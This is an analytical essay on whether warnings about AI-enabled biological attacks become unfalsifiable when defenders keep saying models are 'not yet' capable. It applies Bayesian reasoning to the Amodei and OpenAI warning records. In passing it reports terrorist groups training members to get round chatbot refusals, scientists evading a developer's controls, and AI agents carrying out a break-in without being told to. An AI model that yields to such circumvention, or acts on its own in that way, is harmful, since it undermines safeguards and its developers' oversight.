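# How "not yet" reasoning about AI misuse becomes unfalsifiable

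## What does "not yet" claim, and what would make it unfalsifiable?

A misuse warning is a claim that people will use an AI system to cause serious harm. Company heads, biosecurity researchers and officials have issued many since 2023. The gravest are about biology, where a chatbot might give an ordinary person expertise that only trained specialists have had, and with it the means to kill on a large scale. No such attack is publicly known. Defenders of the warning often say this is because the models are not capable enough yet. That explanation can be correct, but a speaker can also repeat it after every year without an attack. If no number of such years would make the speaker give up the warning, critics call it unfalsifiable.

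In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned a US Senate subcommittee that AI could help people carry out biological attacks within a few years. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) described six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI systems could supply the steps of weapon-making that an attacker cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The systems of the day supplied some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei wrote that without appropriate guardrails there was "a substantial risk" that AI systems would supply all of them in two to three years, which could greatly widen the range of people with the technical means for a large-scale biological attack.

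The two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026. Early in 2026, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* could still report that real AI-enabled bioattacks had not happened. At the end of November 2026, Último Segundo's *Quando doenças são transformadas em armas biológicas* (2026), a Portuguese-language article on biological weapons, still described them as a possible future misuse. The quiet period, meaning the time since a warning in which nobody has publicly reported the predicted harm, has therefore lasted more than three years. "Publicly" matters because security agencies keep some information about biological threats secret and a foiled plot might never reach the press.

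### The four parts of a warning

Most misuse warnings take the form "actor A will use a model with ability C to cause harm H by time T." In Amodei's testimony, C is the ability to fill in the missing steps, A is the wider set of people who lack specialist training, and H is a large-scale biological attack. He attached the date T to C rather than H, forecasting what AI systems would be able to do by 2025 or 2026. He called this a risk and made it conditional on missing guardrails.

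The spoken version of Amodei's testimony, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, omits the written version's condition about guardrails. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* says Amodei "predicted" that malicious actors could use AI to help develop bioweapons within two or three years. This applies the date to the misuse, whereas the written testimony applied it to the ability. The absence of an attack by July 2026 therefore does not refute the written testimony. It comes closer to refuting the newspaper's version, although "could" still allows for no attack.

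Another warning has a definite T but a loosely defined H. In September 2026, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that he and his colleagues expected biology to have its own moment of public alarm. He added that the next year might bring either a disruption like the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face or "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident". Because either event would satisfy H, a computer break-in would be enough, with no pathogen involved.

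The argument rests on several unstated assumptions: someone of type A wants to cause harm H and can get access to the model, the lack of capability C is what has held that person back, and no safeguard will stop the attempt. If these assumptions hold and a model with C exists, H should happen by time T. If T passes without H, at least one of the assumptions is false, but the absence of H alone does not show which.

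A person who answers "not yet" picks C. No model had the ability in time, so no attack came; the attackers' motive, their access and the belief that ability was the obstacle all stay in place. The usual next step is deferral, which means moving the expected harm to a later date or a later model. Two rival explanations fit the same silence:

- The model of the danger was wrong: know-how was never what held attackers back, so supplying it changes little.
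- Safeguards worked: the ability exists, but refusals, monitoring and account bans kept it from the people who would have used it.

Each view has some support. The United States trains nearly 10,000 people a year to doctoral level in the biological and biomedical sciences, as Transformer pointed out, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. This seems to count against the idea that expertise is the bottleneck, but not decisively, since the few people with the skill may not overlap with the few who want to carry out an attack. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history, which makes it very hard to say whether knowledge is the real barrier.

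The safeguards explanation is especially relevant to Amodei's warning, because he made guardrails a condition of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse the company found on its own service, provides some direct evidence for the explanation. One researcher spent weeks using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to plan experiments on adapting avian influenza to mammals. Filters on the stronger models confined the work to the weakest ones, and Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. The same report also describes a case that counts against the explanation, in which Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that resold Claude access to virologists in countries the company does not serve, but the operator was back within days.

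"Not yet" is also hard to reconcile with "safeguards worked." The first means that the model lacked a dangerous ability, while the second means that it had the ability and safeguards prevented its misuse. Both can be true of different models or different actors. But someone who uses both to explain a year without serious incidents involving the same model can account for that year whether or not the model had the ability, and should say which explanation applies.

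### Ability, uplift and thresholds

"Not yet" means something only if somebody can measure C without waiting for an attack. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone. In a trial that Transformer summarised, the non-profit Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt five laboratory tasks, some with an AI model from mid-2025 and some with the internet but no AI. Only 5 to 7% of either group completed the three core tasks, and the model gave no significant advantage. Anthropic's threat investigators use "uplift" somewhat differently, to mean how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it.

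A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in a developer's safety policy, at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic used a rule-out standard when it released the model Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and switched on a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. It treated the threshold as reached because, after testing, it could no longer "confidently rule out" that the model could help people with a basic scientific or technical education make a weapon, though it had not shown that the model could.

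C is always relative to A. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that tests had clearly shown the same Claude Opus 4 to be well below the level needed to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous biological research. So in the same year, the company could not rule out that the model would help near-beginners but was confident that experts would gain little from it. A claim that "the models" were or were not capable in 2025 is incomplete unless the speaker specifies the user.

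Philosophers of science distinguish a central claim from auxiliary hypotheses, the added assumptions needed to derive something observable from it. Here, the central claim is the general belief on which a warning rests. For example, GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, claims that capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than motivation has, and that advanced AI is beginning to close the gap. Nobody can observe that directly, so testing it requires auxiliary hypotheses such as "this year's model is capable enough", "someone with the motive has access to it" and "we would hear of an attack". Someone who says "not yet" withdraws the assumption about this year's model and keeps the central claim.

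### Three things that people call unfalsifiable

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "Nobody can pick this lock in ten minutes" is falsifiable, because one locksmith with a stopwatch could refute it. "Somebody will pick this lock one day" is unfalsifiable, because however long the lock holds, somebody might still pick it later. A misuse warning without a date is also unfalsifiable, since a single attack would confirm it but no period without attacks, however long, could contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper, who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, thought that unfalsifiable statements could still be meaningful and true, but that evidence could not support them because no observation could have contradicted them.

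In arguments about AI the word gets attached to claims in three quite different conditions.

A claim that has been shown to be false was falsifiable. If someone had forecast that an AI-assisted biological attack would kill thousands of people before July 2026, the public record would count against the forecast and settle the question.

Other claims have a clear meaning but no available test. Steph Guerra, who heads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told reporters for the Irish Times piece that nobody can test biology end to end, because nobody can test a person building a bioweapon. In computer security, an evaluator can watch a model attack a simulated network. The comparable experiment in biology is slow and expensive where it is legal, and the most dangerous versions are ruled out. Researchers can test parts of the process, as Active Site did, but must infer the rest. *Newly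 created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for building defences before AI-enabled bioweapons capabilities become "undeniably advanced—or worse, demonstrably effective". Guerra's position is a reason to act before there is proof, and a person can hold it while still being willing to be proved wrong.

The remaining condition concerns how a person defends the claim rather than how the claim is worded. Popper's example was Marxism. In his account, the early theory made testable predictions, and when they failed, its followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Changing the auxiliary hypotheses after each failure so that no observation can count against the central claim is called immunization.

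"Not yet" becomes unfalsifiable when the speaker defines C only as whatever level of ability it takes to bring about H. Then the absence of H always proves that C has not arrived, and only H can show that it has. The warning amounts to the claim that a model capable enough to cause the harm will cause it, which is true of any technology and predicts nothing. Another speaker can use the same words, "the models weren't good enough yet," and make a testable claim if she has named beforehand a test result that would show the ability is present, and has said what she would conclude if H still did not occur after that result. How much her confidence should fall with each year without an attack depends on how probable an attack was supposed to be, but the drop is seldom zero.

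The two-to-three-year horizon is still in use. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists, 70% of whom said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will "within two to three years". This is not evidence that anyone moved a date, since the figure combines respondents who see the danger as present with those who see it ahead, and they are not the people who testified in 2023. But a listener who has heard this interval before needs more than the interval to judge the claim.

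### The record in late 2026

Nobody has publicly reported a mass-casualty biological attack that AI made possible. But it would be wrong, or at least careless, to say that no mass-casualty attack of any kind has involved AI. According to Actualno's *Федерални агенти на САЩ са получили помощ от водещите AI чатботове*, a Bulgarian news account of a US Government Accountability Office report, the auditors noted that AI had reportedly helped with the explosive device in an attack on a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 and with planning a mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. Knowing that AI was involved doesn't tell us whether either attacker would have managed without a chatbot.

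Reports of lesser misuse, in conventional violence, have multiplied quickly. *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'* (Koithara, 2025) reported that two United Nations bodies had still found no confirmed case of AI being used in a terrorist attack. Weeks later, according to Nair, Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, said the absence of such attacks "could suggest the whole issue is overblown". He knew of one person who had discussed a planned attack with a chatbot, a man who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021. By October 2026, *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* (International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, 2026) listed at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

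The most detailed account comes from Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports her findings, which were published in July 2026. The former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to improve explosives, identify captured weapons, plan raids and review them afterwards. Both main factions had set up specialist AI units. Foreign operatives had trained commanders to get round the chatbots' refusals, and The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that Islamic State began such training in 2023.

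These are recollections, and Juelich did not measure uplift or claim that AI had enabled attacks otherwise out of reach. But they describe an organised group with a violent purpose that had access to AI and found the safeguards manageable. Safeguards are therefore a weak explanation for why the group's use of AI stayed conventional, even though some of the interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons. This fits "not yet", but it fits equally well with the view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, that the effect of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

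The public record on the biological side consists mainly of five cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Besides the influenza work, they include a grant application to enhance the chikungunya virus, another on how relatives of smallpox evade the immune system, and two projects on venoms and toxins. The users were working scientists, not the untrained attackers described in the 2023 testimony. Several had links to state programmes, but Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It presented the cases as evidence of dual-use research by people who routinely evade its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats".

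Misuse requires a person who wants the harm, or at least asks for the help. The Hugging Face break-in is a different kind of case, because AI agents carried it out without anyone telling them to. Incidents like this neither confirm nor weaken a warning about what people will do. For biology, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an agent has started a weapons project by itself.

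### An ordinary hypothesis

"Not yet" is still a legitimate hypothesis about what particular models could do for particular users, and for much of the period since 2023 there has been evidence for it that does not depend on the absence of attacks. Amodei reported in 2023 that the models of the time were unreliable at the hard steps. Active Site found no significant benefit to novices from a mid-2025 model, and Anthropic's own tests found its 2025 models well short of helping an expert. As evidence against "not yet", Transformer reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting in virology in the spring of 2025. But answering questions about laboratory work is a different ability from getting a beginner through it, and "not yet" holds up reasonably well as a claim about whether models of that generation could help beginners in this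 way.

It does not carry over automatically to later models. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it could no longer give the assurance about sophisticated users for those models that it gave for the 2025 models. It meant that it was uncertain, not that it had found the ability. If later tests do find the ability, and still no misuse is seen from people who have both the motive and the access, "the models weren't capable enough" will no longer explain why.

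## How much should a quiet period lower belief in a warning?

We can calculate how much a quiet period should lower belief in a warning using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. We give each possibility a probability, remove those that the evidence contradicts, and scale up the rest until they add up to 100%. The starting probabilities below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how likely an AI-enabled biological attack is.

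### A search that may be hopeless

A tourist is waiting at a bus stop at 11:30 p.m. She knows that 60% of the city's routes still run at this hour, but not whether hers does. If it does, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. As each interval passes without a bus, she can ask how likely the bus is to come at all and how likely it is to come in the next five minutes. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out how these two probabilities should change and called them the long-term and short-term hope functions. They note that the mathematics is the same when nobody wants the event to happen.

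The same reasoning applies to a misuse warning, with six generations of AI models in place of the intervals and a mass-casualty attack in place of the bus. A forecaster gives a 60% chance that the attack comes in one of the six generations, each equally likely, and a 40% chance that it comes in none of them. These chances can be divided into ten slots of 10% each, six for the generations and four for "none of them". Each quiet generation removes one of the six and leaves the four alone. After three quiet generations, seven slots remain and three of them are for generations, so the overall belief has fallen from 60% to three sevenths, or 43%. The chance of an attack in the next generation has risen from 10% to one seventh, or 14%. After five quiet generations, only one generation is left, so both figures are 20%.

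In symbols, let L₀ be the starting belief, n the number of generations and i the number that have passed quietly. If the attack is coming in one of the n generations, the chance that it is not in the first i is (n − i)/n. If it is coming in none of them, silence is certain. Bayes' rule divides the probability of "coming, but silent so far" by the total probability of silence:

Lᵢ = [L₀(n − i)/n] / [L₀(n − i)/n + (1 − L₀)] = L₀(n − i)/(n − i·L₀)

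The remaining n − i generations share this belief equally, so the chance for the next one is

Sᵢ = Lᵢ/(n − i) = L₀/(n − i·L₀)

As i grows, Lᵢ falls and Sᵢ rises, so the warning can become less likely to be true even while the next model is the riskiest so far. A forecaster who calls the next model the riskiest so far after every release is therefore not contradicting herself, although people who place the danger in the next model may have other reasons for doing so.

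The rise from 10% to 14% reflects no new information about the fourth model itself. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with a Graham Greene story in which a rich man invites six guests to pull crackers from a barrel, and one cracker may hold a bomb. One guest pushes to the front because, she says, the odds will never be so good again. She is wrong to hurry, because if the chance that there is a bomb is one half, every place in the queue carries the same one-in-twelve risk beforehand. The risk rises only for guests who have already watched others survive.

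Most people get these calculations wrong. Falk and colleagues gave 61 American students two problems each, using versions of the bus problem and a matching problem about a letter that is probably, but not certainly, in one of eight desk drawers. No student produced a correct set of numbers. Thirty-five saw that the long-term hope falls and 27 saw that the short-term hope rises, but only 12 saw both. In two thirds of the answers, the student held one of the two figures constant. One who held the long-term figure constant wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others held the short-term figure constant and subtracted ten points from the long-term figure for every empty drawer.

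In the six-generation example, a believer who makes the first mistake stays at 60% after three quiet generations, and a sceptic who makes the second drops to 30%. The correct answer is 43%. People can make either mistake without wanting to protect a view. Falk and colleagues suggest that the students treated the probability as a fixed property of the desk, like its colour, when it actually described what they knew. Redrawing the problem as a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, helped a good deal, and 18 of 54 new students solved it. None of those 18 could then solve the bus problem, which has the same structure.

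Two assumptions in this calculation matter for AI. One is that every generation is equally dangerous, whereas most warnings imply that later models are more dangerous. Let F be the share of the danger that the forecaster placed in the generations now past. The long-term formula then becomes L₀(1 − F)/(1 − L₀F). If she weighted the six generations in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the first three held only 29% of the danger, and three quiet generations lower her belief to 52% instead of 43%. But the first generation then carried a risk of about 3% under the same weighting, and she should have said so at the time.

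The other assumption is that an attack would be noticed. Falk and colleagues mention that a searcher can overlook a letter in a drawer she has opened, and the public could similarly miss a foiled or secret plot. If the public heard of only half of these events, three quiet generations would lower belief to 53%. Half may be a plausible share for plots, but it is far too low for attacks that kill thousands of people.

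### What deferral does to the sum

Suppose that after each quiet generation the forecaster says she is still 60% confident that the danger lies in the next six. Because she resets i to zero each time, her overall belief stays at 60% and her figure for the next model stays at 10%, whether two or twenty generations have passed quietly.

She might reply that she thinks the chance of an attack is 60% in any six generations, whenever they begin. If every run of six has a 40% chance of passing quietly, the chance of twelve quiet generations is 16% and of twenty-four less than 3%, and it shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. So she was certain from the beginning that an attack would eventually come. A long quiet period should surprise her more and more, but she has allowed for no alternative that it could support.

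Open certainty has the same effect. If L₀ = 1, the long-term formula gives 1 for every i below n. Falk and colleagues use the example of Sherlock Holmes, who is sure that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon hides a pearl. With each bust smashed, he has more reason to expect the pearl in the next, until he is certain it is in the last. In the story he is right. If the sixth bust had been empty, the formula would have given zero divided by zero, leaving Holmes no rule for what to believe next. Someone who was certain of an attack within six generations is in the same position if the sixth passes without one, and the easiest way out is to add more generations.

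*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) gives the usual remedy, Cromwell's rule, which is never to assign a probability of 0 or 1 to a claim about the world. The rule also applies to sceptics, because someone who starts by giving a warning zero probability will never raise it, whatever tests of later models find.

A forecaster may instead choose a longer horizon. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance of an attack at some point in the next twelve generations. Spread evenly, that is 5% per generation, so she should have given 5% in her first warning, not 10%.

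| Quiet generations so far | Six-generation horizon: overall belief | Six-generation horizon: chance for the next | Twelve-generation horizon: overall belief | Twelve-generation horizon: chance for the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 60% | 5% |
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 58% | 5% |
| 3 | 43% | 14% | 53% | 6% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 47% | 7% |
| 6 | 0% | – | 43% | 7% |

With a longer horizon, a quiet period lowers belief in the warning less, because each generation carried less risk from the start. If a forecaster initially gave a 10% chance of misuse in each generation, and after three quiet generations she extends her horizon to twelve in total, she now claims 53% belief in the warning, although her original forecast supports only 43%.

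The forecaster can still honestly shift her belief toward later models. Suppose the 40% she placed outside the original six generations consisted of 10 points for an attack in some later generation and 30 for no attack ever. After six quiet generations only those 40 points remain, so her probability that an attack will ever come is 10 out of 40, or 25%, down from 70%. She also expects any attack to come later than she once did. New information can justify a longer horizon too, such as a trial in which a model helped beginners less than she had assumed. She can then cite the trial, and other people can check it.

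### Which belief takes the blame

The hope function models a warning as a single claim, but someone who says "not yet" keeps the central claim, that capable AI will lead to attacks, and gives up only the auxiliary hypothesis that the current model is capable enough. The physicist Pierre Duhem observed that a failed prediction never shows which of the hypotheses behind it is false, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all beliefs about the world. On a strict reading of this Duhem–Quine thesis, the defender of a warning may always blame the model's lack of ability.

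Bayesian philosophers answer that the blame can be divided, in proportions that depend on how probable each part was beforehand. The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed one way of doing this in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), and the psychologist Samuel Gershman used it to explain why beliefs survive contrary evidence. Write h for the central claim, a for the auxiliary hypothesis and d for what people observed, here a year without an attack. P(a|h) is the probability that the current model is dangerous enough, supposing that the central claim is true. The formula, as given by Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, is

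P(h|d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h)·P(h))

If the forecaster's belief in the central claim is 0.7, the claim is true in 70 of 100 equally likely scenarios. If she gave the current model a 20% chance of being dangerous enough, it is dangerous enough in 14 of those 70. The quiet year rules out those 14, leaving 86 scenarios. The claim is true in 56 of them, so her belief falls to 0.65. If she instead gave the model an 80% chance, the quiet year rules out 56 scenarios. The claim is then true in 14 of the remaining 44, so her belief falls to 0.32.

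On these assumptions, if the central claim is true and the year was quiet, the model was not dangerous enough. Anyone who still holds the claim after a quiet year is therefore right to conclude "not yet". The mistake is to then use that conclusion as the starting estimate. Suppose a forecaster said before the year that, if the claim was true, the model had an 80% chance of being dangerous enough. After a quiet year, her belief in the claim should be 0.32. She can't justify a belief of 0.65 by lowering the 80% to 20% after the fact.

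Gershman defends Bayesian theories of the mind against the charge that they can fit anything. If an experimenter can measure a person's prior belief, and how probable that person thought the evidence was under each hypothesis, Bayes' rule allows only one resulting belief. Likewise, the probabilities a forecaster stated beforehand determine how a quiet period should change her belief in each hypothesis. If she gave no figures, nobody can tell whether she has lowered her belief in the warning by the right amount. Saying that a dangerous ability "cannot be ruled out" doesn't solve this, since an evaluator might say it when she thinks the probability is 5% or when she thinks it is 50%.

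Small reductions in belief also add up. Each quiet period multiplies the odds on the central claim (the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false) by 1 − P(a|h). Suppose a forecaster starts at 70% and says "probably not yet" of every new model, giving it a 20% chance of being dangerous enough, given that the earlier ones were not. She should be at 49% after four quiet generations and at 20% after ten. Her belief could stay at 70% only if she had said "certainly not yet" each time, and a person who says that about each model as it appears has never warned anyone about a model they could use.

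### Stubborn belief without bias

Psychologists have usually attributed resistance to contrary evidence to motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits them. Gershman argues that a perfectly rational person could show the same resistance, provided she starts with a strong belief in the central claim and has auxiliary hypotheses that would make the contrary evidence unsurprising. Suppose two people both see a 50% chance that the current model is dangerous enough. After a quiet year, someone who was 90% sure of the central claim should be 82% sure, while someone who was 50% sure should be 33% sure. Their disagreement has grown, although they saw the same evidence and neither made a mistake.

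A defender of AI warnings could fairly cite Gershman's argument. Holding on to a belief after one quiet year does not show bad faith, and someone with strong independent reasons for the central claim should move fewer percentage points than someone without them. But both people's odds halved, and after five such years the more confident person should be at 22%. Gershman says only that stubbornness is not proof of irrationality, and he calls it an unresolved empirical question whether people actually reason this way.

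*When Rituals Fail* applies his account to rainmaking. When the rain does not come, the community may blame a broken taboo or a lack of ritual purity and keep its faith in the ritual. Under the rule about prior statements, the effect on belief should depend on how common the community thought taboo-breaking was before the ritual failed. If it expected most rituals to be free of interference, each failure should weaken its belief in rainmaking itself.

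Gershman's treatment also removes some of the stigma from ad hoc explanations, which people add to explain a failure after it happens. In 1845 the astronomers Le Verrier and Adams explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing an unseen planet, and a year later observers found Neptune. Le Verrier made the same kind of proposal for Mercury, supposing a planet called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit. For Gershman, an ad hoc hypothesis is one that has a low prior probability and fits the evidence well, and its quality depends only on those two quantities.

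*Evidence and Elimination* (2025) uses the same mathematics to derive a penalty for rescuing a theory with an explanation that needs fine tuning or conflicts with other evidence. Such an explanation lowers the probability that the whole theory gave to what people observed. Popper used a rule of method to condemn immunizing theories against refutation, but on this account the penalty follows from keeping one's probabilities consistent. The penalty for saying "the model was not capable enough" is small if tests had pointed that way before the quiet year, as the Active Site trial did for beginners using a mid-2025 model. It is large if the same speaker had been calling the model dangerous.

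### What the formula assumes

Strevens's formula rests on strong assumptions. It assigns a quiet year a probability of zero if the central claim and the auxiliary hypothesis (that the model is dangerous enough) are both true, and a probability of one otherwise. Gershman calls part of this the consistency assumption: if the central claim is true and the auxiliary hypothesis is false, any remaining alternative explanation must make the quiet year nearly certain. He defends it by arguing that people tend to consider few explanations at a time and to prefer those that make the evidence nearly certain. This claim about human psychology does not show that a year without biological attacks in fact has few possible explanations, or that they make such a year nearly certain.

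The formula also requires the evidence to affect the central claim only by ruling out the combination of h and a. Gershman repeats this caveat from Strevens and adds that exceptions are probably rare. Misuse may be an exception, because reports about what armed groups wanted and tried can still appear in a year without biological attacks, and those reports bear directly on the central claim.

"Dangerous enough" also combines several auxiliary hypotheses, about access and safeguards as well as ability. Suppose the forecaster gave the model an 80% chance of being capable, a 50% chance that a willing attacker would get access to it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The product is 20%, so her belief in the central claim should fall only to 0.65, even though she thought the model was probably capable. She can fairly use this defence if she gave all three figures in advance,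 but not if she gave only the 80% and brought up the safeguards a year later.

Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of analysis solves Duhem's problem. Strevens offered his formula because he thought the standard Bayesian solution begged the question against people who say the problem has no solution. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares his proposal with an earlier one by John Dorling and prefers Dorling's. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo rejects the whole approach. She argues that reconstructing the episode in terms of degrees of belief does not show which hypothesis to blame, although scientists regularly tackle such problems and often solve them.

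Her objection is strong when the inputs are guesses. Nobody can look up P(a|h) for a chatbot, and two forecasters who invent different values will divide the blame differently without either making a mistake. This is another reason to test a model's ability directly instead of inferring it from the quiet year. The formula is still useful for checking consistency, because it shows what an estimate of 20% or 80% commits a person to, even though it cannot determine which was right.

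### When attacks would be rare anyway

For biological attacks, the least realistic assumption is that there would be zero chance of a quiet year if the warning were true. Such attacks are rare and take time to prepare, so a year could pass without one even if people who mean harm had a capable model.

Falk and colleagues consider a wait with no deadline, for buses that arrive at random, on average once every half hour. Because there is no final interval by which the bus must have come, a quiet period no longer raises the probability for the intervals that remain. It lowers both the chance that a bus will ever come and the chance that one will come in the next interval. In the six-generation example, suppose that if the warning is true, each generation independently has a one-in-six chance of bringing an attack. Three quiet generations then lower the overall belief from 60% to 46% and the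 chance for the next generation from 10% to 8%. Silence alone therefore does not show that "the next model is the riskiest so far." That claim also requires either a fixed period within which the attack must come or a separate reason to think that each model is more dangerous than the one before.

If attacks come at random at an average rate of r a year, the probability of none in t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. Compare a warning that capable AI causes attacks at that rate with the alternative that it causes none, and begin with a belief of 50% in each. After t quiet years, belief in the warning should be

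e^(−rt) / (e^(−rt) + 1)

If the warning means one attack a decade on average, the chance of two quiet years is 82% even when the warning is true, so belief falls only from 50% to 45%. If it means one attack a year, the chance of two quiet years is 14%, and belief falls to 12%. Belief in the one-a-decade warning would take twenty quiet years to fall that far. Attacks that happen without AI do not alter the result, because it depends only on how much AI adds to the rate. Two quiet years would therefore also lower belief from 50% to 45% in the claim that AI will raise the rate from one attack a decade to two.

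The years count only from when a capable model became available to people who might misuse it, which brings back the not-yet explanation. The forecaster described earlier was 70% sure of the central claim and gave the current model an 80% chance of being dangerous enough. Under Strevens's formula, her confidence in the claim fell to 32% after one quiet year. If she had also said that a dangerous model would cause about one attack in ten years, it should fall only to 68%. She would then hardly need "not yet", because the rarity of attacks explains the quiet year. But this works only if she meant that rate when she gave the warning, and listeners who heard "within two or three years" may have understood something much more frequent. Whether to take precautions against a danger that quiet years can hardly test is a separate question, which depends on how many people an attack might kill as well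 as on its probability.

A quiet period is much better at ruling out frequent events than rare ones. A note by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), reproduced with the online text of Falk and colleagues, shows this for the arrival of AI itself. In its example, a coin with an unknown chance of landing on "AI" is tossed once a year, starting with the field's founding conference in 1956. If that chance were 90%, fifty-six years without AI would be almost impossible, and if it were 10%, they would happen only 0.3% of the time. But such a run would barely help distinguish a chance of one in a hundred from one in a million.

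The same filtering applies to a warning whose rate is uncertain. Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to capable AI causing one attack a year, 25% to one attack in ten years, and 50% to none. After two quiet years, the probability of the yearly rate has fallen to just under 5%, while that of the ten-year rate has risen slightly to just under 28%, making the slower rate six times as probable as the faster one. She can say that attacks, if they come, will probably be rarer than she had feared, but she also has to report that her belief that they will come at all has dropped from 50% to 32%.

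## Why is the danger so often placed in the next model?

A forecaster who thinks the danger is spread over several generations of models can honestly say, after each generation passes without serious harm, that the next is the riskiest so far. To tell this apart from postponing a prediction, we have to compare what the same speaker said at different times. If one expert warned about 2025 and another now warns about 2027, neither has postponed a prediction. OpenAI and Dario Amodei have both been giving warnings for long enough to make the comparison. Both records start at OpenAI, where Amodei worked in 2019 and co-authored the paper that introduced the language model GPT-2.

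### OpenAI from GPT-2 to GPT-5.2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text in a plausible style. It withheld the full version out of concern that people could use it to write fake news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It released a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August, and monitored for misuse throughout. In November it released the full model and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

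OpenAI had already published samples of what GPT-2 could write, so this was a warning about harm. OpenAI gave no date for that harm and called its decision an experiment that might prove mistaken. Very little of the feared harm came from GPT-2 itself, but the wider worry about cheap machine-written text has held up better. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), in an article sceptical about AI and bioweapons, mentioned in passing that commentators were already using the word "slop" for the shoddy AI-generated material flooding search results. OpenAI could say, and would be partly right, that it identified the right kind of harm but expected it from too early a model. However, shoddy text is a milder problem than the deliberate deception it had warned of.

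When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it described biological risks, among others, in the system card, the document that reports the company's tests of a model. It wrote that GPT-4's information was "most likely to be useful for individuals and non-state actors" without formal scientific training. The concern was that GPT-4 could gather public but hard-to-find material and make it understandable to a non-expert. OpenAI was about to sell this model, so at this stage any danger lay in the present. Lentzos and colleagues replied that anyone with above-average search skills could already find much, if not all, of this information.

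By February 2025 OpenAI was placing the more serious danger in models it expected soon. In the system card for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes reports, it described its models as "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and said it expected them to cross that threshold soon. In June 2025 it said it expected upcoming models to reach "High", the level in its safety policy for such help. Both times OpenAI was forecasting what its models would be able to do, without predicting an attack.

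The June forecast formally came true within weeks, when OpenAI treated a new product as High in July and GPT-5 as High in August. "We decided to treat this launch as High capability", it wrote of GPT-5, as quoted in BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics*. This was a precaution, taken without definite evidence that the model could give a novice that level of help. In December 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI again wrote "on the cusp", this time about whether GPT-5.2 could help novices cause serious biological harm.

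OpenAI was therefore still using the phrase "on the cusp" ten months and several models after first using it. The repetition may be innocent, since tests cannot locate the line precisely and OpenAI had already switched on the safeguards that go with crossing it. But the phrase can describe any number of models in a row. Suppose that in February it meant the next major model had an even chance of crossing the line. At those odds, the chance that three models in a row would all stop short was one in eight. If OpenAI believed that they had all stopped short, it should have concluded that the line was probably further away than it had thought. If it believed that one of them had crossed, the phrase was out of date. Without a probability, readers cannot tell which of these OpenAI believed, or whether it had learned nothing either way.

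### Amodei from 2023 to 2026

The two to three years in Amodei's July 2023 testimony referred to when AI might be able to supply every missing step in making a biological weapon. The evidence at the end of that period was mixed. The Active Site trial had found no significant benefit to novices from a mid-2025 model. But SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises an April 2026 New York Times investigation, describes much more capable help than Amodei had found in 2023. Biosecurity experts who test chatbots for the companies reported getting detailed answers about several stages of an attack. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it".

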